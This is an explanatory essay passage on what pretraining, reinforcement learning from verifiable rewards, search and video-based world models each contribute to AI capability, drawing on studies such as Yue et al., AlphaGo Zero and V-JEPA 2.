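Making models larger was also an expensive way to improve their mathematics. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for a version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini did far better at mathematics than GPT-4.5 at a much lower price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, which came out later that year, than for that of GPT-4.5, because it had shifted its emphasis to post-training.

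### GPT-4o against o3

The opposite comparison is between GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same base model but different later training. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149. Lorica highlights the pair without naming the index, which is almost certainly the Epoch Capabilities Index, because Kaplan compares that index with loss in the article Lorica is discussing.

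Epoch AI itself has listed o3 at 147, with a 90 percent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The other figure may come from the version of the index that Anthropic uses internally, or from a new statistical method that, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch adopted on 4 November 2026. The two-point difference is small compared with a gap of about 20 points.

That 22-point gap is large. Epoch found that after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

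Most of the gain probably came from reasoning. OpenAI reported at the launch that it raised both reinforcement learning compute and thinking time by another factor of ten for o3 and still saw clear improvements. Factual knowledge changed less. On SimpleQA, o1, which has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scored 47 percent against GPT-4o's 38, so longer thinking improved factual recall slightly but did not bring it close to GPT-4.5's.

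However, the index does not measure depth separately, and some of o3's lead may come from its having also learned to use tools. Mowshowitz compares a similar pair of larger models, noting that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses even though GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later and is far more capable.

The base model may still have contributed to depth. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the first promising results on reasoning training, in mid-2023, as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. On that view, some of o3's depth was a latent ability of a base model much like GPT-4o's. The comparison shows that loss is a poor guide to a finished model's depth, but it doesn't show how much of that depth came from pretraining.

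### Reasoning without written steps

A stronger test of pretraining is whether models with a lower loss do better when they can't use a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that they do, and that some changes to the network's design also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence and concluded that lower perplexity consistently brings better performance without a chain of thought.

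Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured this ability in December 2025 by having models answer mathematics problems immediately and comparing their results with how long each problem takes a typical AIME entrant. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take an entrant around three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the minutes are approximate, but the trend is clear.

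These gains can be compatible with the slow growth in serial depth, because serial depth is only an upper limit and a better-trained network can use its layers more efficiently. It can do more steps in parallel, or recall a result that a weaker model would have to calculate. Some of the improvement in "reasoning" without written steps is therefore probably a form of breadth. This makes no difference to someone who wants a correct answer, but it means the gains might be much smaller on problems like the cup swaps, where recall is of little use.

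draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once per token and so gets more serial steps without more parameters. If the report is right, GPT-6 Astra's skill without written reasoning comes partly from its architecture, which makes it weaker evidence about the effects of lower loss.

### The same later training on a larger base

A base model's size might also matter more for what it can learn through reinforcement learning than for what it can do on its own. Raschka calls pretraining the foundation for later progress through reinforcement learning. A clean test would give the same reinforcement learning to base models of several sizes, all pretrained in the same way, and compare their depth. The companies that could run this test at the frontier have published little like it.

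DeepSeek's experiments come fairly close. The company trained its own 671-billion-parameter base model and the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier with similar reinforcement learning, without any human reasoning to copy. After training, the larger model solved more than 70 percent of the AIME problems, up from about 16 percent, and the smaller one solved just under half. The larger model has slightly fewer layers, 61 against 64, so its advantage cannot have come from fitting more stages into each pass. But the two base models came from different companies and were trained on different text, and the reinforcement learning runs may have differed in length, so not all of the gap is due to size.

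Ivanov's comparison of 19 open reasoning models supports the same conclusion, though its results too may partly reflect the extra effort companies put into post-training their largest models.

Some outside observers have inferred from the prices and knowledge cutoffs of OpenAI's models that the company trains a smaller base model heavily with reinforcement learning, then releases a larger one with only enough of this training to outperform it. If so, a larger base model needs less reinforcement learning to reach the same level. This is conjecture, and the observers disagree about which releases had a new base model.

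Larger base models therefore reason more deeply as well as knowing more. GPT-4.5 solved several times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, and models with lower loss solve harder problems without writing out any steps. Pretraining is still a slow and expensive way to gain depth compared with reinforcement learning, probably because finished text leaves out so much of the reasoning behind it. This inefficiency is not a human limit, and the evidence does not show depth levelling off as the loss falls.

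## Learning from outcomes instead of examples

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human-written reasoning. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a check identifies which ones worked, and training makes those more likely. In principle, this lets the model learn things that go beyond what people have written. But a language model's first attempts come from a network that has learned to imitate people, and researchers disagree about how much this limits it.

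### Attempt, check, strengthen

Take a maths problem to which the developer knows the answer. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, sampled so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the solutions that beat the group's average, and lowers them in the others.
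4. The adjusted model moves on to the next problem.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. GRPO, a widely used version, takes each solution's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that solution. If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

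Pretraining strengthens every token of human-written text, right or wrong. When a model learns from outcomes, it writes the text itself, and the result determines what training strengthens. The Output claim therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that the imitator copies its writers' probabilities.

Suppose that in some chess position a sacrifice wins and the solid move only draws, but only one player in twenty sees the sacrifice. Lowering the temperature of a model that imitates these players would remove the sacrifice from its play. But if the model plays the position 1,000 times at temperature 1 and learns from the results, it will play the sacrifice in about 50 games, and training will keep raising the move's probability because those games end in wins. Unlike a majority vote, learning from results also removes mistakes that most players make, because those moves lose games.

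Learning from outcomes requires at least one attempt to succeed, and each attempt teaches the model very little. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) estimates that the model learns about one bit from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Pretraining, by contrast, corrects the model at every token.

### A check or an opinion

Whether reinforcement learning escapes the imitation ceiling depends on where the reward comes from. If a panel of club players graded the chess moves without seeing how the games end, and most of them took the sacrifice for a blunder, the same four steps would eliminate the sacrifice. Plain imitation would have kept it at 5 percent. So reinforcement learning does not by itself refute the Judgement claim, and with raters who share a mistake it can do worse than copying them.

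Training with an answer key falls between learning from examples and learning from outcomes. Whether an answer is right doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the solution, but somebody had to find the correct answer first. Silver and Sutton warn about training an agent to match experts' answers. They write that an agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about physical problems in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newton's terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

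Some results can be checked without anyone knowing the answer in advance. A program either passes its tests or fails them, a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and the rules of a game determine who won. Reinforcement learning has its clearest successes where results can be checked this way.

### Go without human games

The board game Go offers a clean comparison between imitation and learning from outcomes. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server.

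AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself. In each position it tried out 1,600 continuations, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. This search usually found a better move than the network's own first choice. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner more accurately.

The first adjustment used the same kind of loss as a language model's pretraining, so AlphaGo Zero also learned by prediction. But its network was predicting the moves of a search that played a little better than the network alone. Unlike a fixed collection of human games, this search improved whenever the network did.

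After three days, the two networks compared as follows on games between human professionals:

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program played better Go and was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from scratch. The second row is less certain because, according to the paper's text, the human-trained network was the better judge of winners, while the figures in that row come from the paper's table of errors.

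After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it came to prefer some previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

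Silver and colleagues then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days and 29 million games and matched it against AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but had started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Starting from human games evidently did not stop Master from far surpassing people. It may have made Master weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but Master also relied on some hand-designed features, which may have contributed to its defeat.

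### AlphaProof

Formal mathematical proofs allow a similar check. Every step is written in a language precise enough for a program to verify, so a wrong proof gets no reward however convincing it looks. According to Silver and Sutton, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton say that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

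AlphaProof resembles the way developers now train language models more closely than AlphaGo Zero does, because it started with human work and then learned mostly from its own.

### Why language models start from human text

A game of Go between two players who move at random still ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from at the start of training. A language model that began by producing random text would have almost no successes to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in 10^47.

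Pretraining solves this problem because a base model already gets some fraction of problems right, and reinforcement learning can work on those. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that pretraining may also limit what the model can learn afterwards. The model's attempts come from what it learned in pretraining. Attempts far from that are usually nonsense, so they fail the check and become rarer still. Reinforcement learning may therefore bring out abilities the model already had without adding new ones.

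### The case that it only surfaces ability

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the ability is there in some sense, however rarely it shows. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1 percent, that is 1 percent for one try and 92 percent for 256.

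They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. (For programming and images, the starting models had already had some instruction tuning.) The trained versions were much better at a single try. When both had tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one run they followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training and measured it on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on:

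| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first try but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The trained model could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model could solve all but one of those.

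A model given many tries can also guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound argument for most of these problems. They also found that base models gave high probability to the solutions that trained models wrote, though they checked this on only two problems.

Training a small model to predict the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 did add to its ability, which reinforcement learning had not done. The trained model solved more problems than its base model, however many tries each was given.

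The evidence is somewhat weaker than the headline. The loss of reach is small early in training, and most of the trained versions did slightly better than the base model on an easier benchmark, where the base model already solved 96.2 percent of problems within 256 tries. However, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found the same overall pattern as Yue and colleagues, in which models lost more questions than they gained even as their single-try accuracy rose.

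Training on outcomes can be very useful even if it only makes an existing ability show up more often. A person who asks a question once, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, gains little from a model that answers correctly once in 256 tries.

### Gains that the totals hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the total is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new. The model usually makes eight attempts at each problem during training. If one succeeds, its chance of success per attempt is probably near one in eight, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is then within about 10^−15 of 1. Further practice on that problem can't raise the total, yet most of the training goes on such problems. This practice also narrows the variety of solutions the model writes, so it no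 longer solves some hard problems that it used to solve occasionally.

Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average single-try score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the score for 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their training penalised failed attempts even when all eight had failed, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes.

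The improvement was mostly small. The final method raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 tries from 16 to 19 (53.3 to 63.3 percent), but it gained 0.4, 0 and 0.2 percentage points on three other benchmarks. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time.

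### From never to always

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 tries.

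The model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards, because it had no successes to strengthen. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. So they used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then it abruptly found the strategy and ended up solving all of them.

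This is good evidence against the strong version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The model went from a success rate too low to detect to complete mastery without copying anyone's solutions. It did need partial credit along the way, though, and people decided what earned it. In a related task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills but mostly failed when the problem required a different kind of idea.

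*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports something similar for a model that reads images as well as text. Before training, it never solved mazes of five or more steps, even in 512 tries. Training extended its reach from two steps to about six.

### How sharpening can become a new ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why both sides have good evidence. As with the cup swaps, small gains in reliability per step greatly improve the chance of completing a long solution. A model that gets 80 percent of single steps right has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of solving a 50-step problem, so all 256 tries will almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 97 percent per step, its chance rises to 22 percent.

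In that example the model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew, which lets it solve problems that were out of its reach. "Surfacing" is accurate about the steps but misleading about the problems. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. So "already in the base model" can only mean that the base model finds a correct solution within some practical number of tries.

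A harder question is whether reinforcement learning can supply a step or a strategy that pretraining left out. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first taught the model by example to work forwards, to work backwards, or to do either at random. Then they applied reinforcement learning on longer problems:

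| Strategies taught by example | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

The model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each problem. The models that knew only one never found the other, and the researchers saw no new strategy emerge in any run. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where reinforcement learning greatly improved isolated skills but left models scoring near zero on problems that needed a new approach. In most cases it also failed to teach models to combine two skills they had practised separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning does teach new combinations if the model has learned the component skills well enough beforehand.

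### Separating the two shares in a small model

Most of these studies start from models whose pretraining text is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the text themselves. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths.

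On problems as short as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the score for the first try but not for 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems it also raised the score for 128 tries, by up to 42 percent, provided that the training problems were slightly longer than those in pretraining, at 11 to 14 operations. Training on much longer problems did not work because the model almost never solved one.

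They also varied how much of the pretraining text described a second kind of situation, such as a school instead of a zoo. When it made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the text, reinforcement learning could not carry the model's reasoning over to that situation. One percent was enough for the reasoning to carry over well, even on the longest problems.

This is the best available answer to what each stage contributes, though it comes from tiny models and artificial problems. Pretraining has to supply at least a minimal version of the basic skills, and reinforcement learning can then extend them a little beyond what pretraining covered. Further training may extend them more, because problems that were too hard before may now be just within reach, and the researchers suggest updating the training problems as this happens. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through a long series of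 such small steps.

None of the studies tested training at anything near a leading company's scale. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

### Sutton and Patel on where to start

If pretraining limits what a model tries, it may be the wrong place to begin. Sutton thinks it is, and his objection goes back to his 2019 essay. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that can use ever more computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models fit both categories. Sutton told Patel that adding human knowledge to them works and "feels good", but that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why such learning couldn't start from a language model, Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents it. He said that in practice people get locked into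 the human-knowledge approach, though he admitted that he was speculating about why.

Sutton also denies that imitation is a basic way of learning in nature. He argues that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that squirrels learn about the world without schooling. Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

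Patel gave a fuller answer a little later on his own podcast. He argues that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long and the reward is how well the model predicted that token. The comparison is useful but leaves out Sutton's point that predicting a text does not change it. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier tokens, even when they are wrong, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

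Patel's better argument is that human text is a useful starting point. He borrows a comparison between pretraining text and fossil fuels, which will run out but which got civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. Models that began with human text have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knows how to train a model to do that from scratch. He cares less about whether pretraining gives a model knowledge of the world or only of what people say than about whether it helps the model learn from real outcomes.

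Results in Go support part of each position. Master began with human games and became superhuman, as Patel would expect, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger without using any. Patel grants this, and notes that the later programs without human data also used much more compute. He expects systems that learn from scratch to win eventually, but thinks language models will probably reach human-level general intelligence first and then help build those systems.

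Investors are now paying to test whether Sutton is right, partly by funding Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company has to work out how to get a first success in a world that, unlike Go, has no fixed set of moves and no guaranteed winner.

### The proofs of 2026

Systems first trained on human text have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical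 to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These cases were part of a broader pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been settled in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying enough cases, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

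The writers of the training text had tried and failed to solve these problems, some for decades. So a system that starts from human text can surpass the people who wrote it, at least in mathematics. If pretraining imposes a ceiling, some of what developers do afterward can take a model past it.

People may have contributed more to some results than the announcements suggest. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematics is also the subject where grounded rewards are easiest to obtain, since a computer can check a proof without any experiment. The results are much weaker evidence about fields where checking an idea requires a laboratory or takes a decade.

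### Pretraining, reinforcement learning or search?

What the models learned from text, what they learned from rewards, and the searching they did on the problem itself all contributed to the proofs, and there may have been other factors. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work. A finished proof doesn't show which of these supplied its main idea, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to imitation.

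Silver and colleagues found that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played its likeliest move without search. A gap of 200 points means winning three games in four. The network alone was rated slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Most of the program's margin over people therefore came from looking ahead during the game, even though the network guiding the search had learned everything from outcomes.

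OpenAI's language models began producing major mathematical results only once pretraining had brought the loss down to about 0.76, which suggests that better pretraining helped. But those models also had the company's newest reinforcement learning, so the timing can't separate the two effects. A developer could test them separately by giving an older and a newer base model the same reinforcement learning and the same number of agents, then varying the reinforcement learning on a single base model. Every version would work on the same unsolved problems.

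## Learning from video and sensory data

Reinforcement learning lets a model get beyond human writing by trying things and checking the results. Video offers another route because it records what objects did, whether or not anyone could have explained it. A model can learn from video by prediction alone, as it does from text.

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this route. He is a Turing Award winner who ran Meta's AI research for 12 years and left in late 2025 to found the company AMI Labs. LeCun finds language models useful but thinks text alone will never bring them to human-level intelligence. His most quoted argument compares the text used to train a large model with the data that reaches a small child through the eyes.

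### The bytes a child sees

In March 2024 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a large model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. As Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records, he said that reading it all would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun put the flow through the optic nerve at about 20 million bytes a second, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. That gives:

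16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes = 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

The child has taken in almost 60 times as much as the model.

LeCun later changed both figures. In the version quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the text totals 10^14 bytes and the optic nerve carries only about one million bytes a second. The child's total is 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, a little over half the model's, which LeCun rounds up to 10^14. He repeated the rounded comparison in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun drew the same conclusion from both versions, although the ratio fell by a factor of 100 between them.

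Both versions assume that a byte of video carries about as much useful information as a byte of text. By that measure, three hours of staring at a blank wall would be worth as much as 50 years of reading for eight hours a day, since each comes to about 10 billion bytes. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant but argues that it still contains a lot of information about how the world works. The sentence "Glasses break when they fall on stone" takes under 40 bytes and applies to every glass, while a two-second film of one glass breaking takes two million. But the film also shows how the pieces scatter, which hardly anyone would write down.

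The amount of language a child hears is better evidence for LeCun's side. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 200,000 times as many. Something other than the quantity of language must explain how children learn to talk. Sight is one candidate, but so are the brain's inherited structure and the child's chance to act and get a response.

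### Predicting frames or predicting summaries

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands of them. The number of possible colour images just 256 pixels on each side has about 473,000 digits, so no model can list them all.

The simplest alternative is to make one best guess for each pixel. If a leaf is equally likely to be bright or dark, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between, so the predicted frame is blurred. This is LeCun's main objection to predicting pixels.

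Current video generators mostly avoid the blur with a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real frames and the network learns to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and produce one sharp possible future instead of an average of them all, though it still has to generate every detail, down to individual leaves.

LeCun favours a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each patch of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor network uses the summaries of the visible patches to predict those of the hidden ones.

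| | Frame prediction | JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Earlier frames, often with a written description | A clip with some patches removed |
| What the model predicts | The missing frames, as pixels or in a compressed form that converts back to pixels | The encoder's summaries of the missing patches |
| What it discards | Little that a viewer would notice | Whatever the summaries leave out, ideally details nobody could predict |

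If the encoder gave every patch the same summary, its predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, Meta's version, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), takes the summaries to be predicted from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training never adjusts this copy directly to make its summaries easier to predict.

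A drawback of the design is that each JEPA produces its own prediction targets. Researchers can compare two language models by their losses on the same test text, but a low loss for a JEPA may only mean that its summaries contain little information.

### Telling the possible from the impossible

Psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas et al., 2025) adapts this test for models. The two videos in each pair differ in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again. The model predicts what will come next in each video, and the video with the larger prediction error counts as its choice of the impossible one. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

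V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, chose correctly 98 percent of the time on one set of videos, 66 percent on a second and 62 percent on a third. A model that predicted pixels did barely better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned mainly from text. A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance.

The comparison with the language models is less reliable than the one with pixel prediction. The language models produce only text, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. These models are also old now. V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on collisions, where two objects have to interact precisely.

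What V-JEPA learned is well within human ability. Almost nobody writes down that a ball behind a screen still exists, because every writer already knows it. The result is evidence that video can supply common knowledge that text omits, but it doesn't show that video can take a model beyond human ability.

### Planning for a robot arm

In April 2026, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). Ordinary video doesn't record which actions caused what, so V-JEPA 2 needed a second stage of training to become a world model in this sense.

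Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. People had steered the arm by remote control, but the predictor learned what each movement led to, not how to copy them, so a failed grasp was as useful as a successful one. This removes the problem behind the Output claim, that an imitator's average work is no better than its sources'.

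To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. A program generates 800 small movements, and the model predicts a summary of the scene after each one. The program keeps the movements whose predicted summaries are closest to the summary of the photograph, then draws new movements near the best ones. It repeats this process ten times, makes the chosen move and starts again from the new camera image.

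The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories that were absent from the training data. In one of them they compared three systems. Octo had learned to copy more than a million recorded robot movements. Cosmos, a video generator, had trained on 20 million hours of video and planned in the same way as V-JEPA 2, but by generating images. Each system had ten attempts per task:

| Successes out of 10 | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
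|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Cosmos also took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably, but the difference in results with the cup is large.

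People still did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. This probably explains why the arm succeeded more often at placing the cup than at just grasping it. The model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead, so it could not plan long tasks without such help. The researchers also manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

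Planning for longer tasks has since improved. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns its summaries, its predictions and a way of proposing good movements together instead of in separate stages. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long tasks and from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and it planned 32 times faster. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen V-JEPA encoder but replaces the 62 hours of training data with a large mixture of robot demonstrations.

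### Tasks a video generator never trained for

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested whether Veo 3, Google's video generator, could do tasks it had not been trained for, as language models can. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, such as moving a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls, and checked the eight-second video it produced. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

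Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds and show which things would float. Given ten tries at each maze, it solved 78 percent of five-by-five mazes, while Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14 percent. Veo 3 was still far from reliable, since a success rate of about one in seven per try would be enough to reach 78 percent. Both versions did worse than guessing on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape.

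Some of the skill may not have come from video. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and the researchers think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, which makes the maze result more convincing evidence of skill learned from video.

Later tests found worse results. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in which videos look coherent but break the rules of the problem. The generator Kling 1.6 scored 77 percent for the visual quality of its intermediate steps but got 1.6 percent of the answers right. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), leading generators including Seedance 2.0 succeeded less than a quarter of the time on tasks where the video had to follow from logical premises, and almost never on interactive tasks.

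These failures resemble those of base language models, which also got most hard problems wrong before developers trained them with reinforcement learning. Wiedemer and colleagues make the same comparison and expect similar training to help. A program can check a maze solution as easily as a sum, so this can at least be tested.

### Does video improve reasoning about text?

If video made models better at reasoning in words, developers would have a large new supply of training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) estimates that the web's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, compared with 510 trillion for the text of all indexed web pages. The direct tests so far suggest that training on video improves reasoning in words only a little or not at all.

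Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one model from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of raw video. The second model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the first, but did slightly worse on a collection of notes unlike its training text. The researchers wanted to know whether video would do any harm, and they regard the result as good news. Another 520 billion tokens of text would almost certainly have helped more than the video did.

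The models' design may have limited the benefit. In part of each layer, text and video tokens used separate parameters, which reduces interference but also limits how much learning from one kind of data can help with the other. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters active per token, and perplexity is a poor measure of reasoning.

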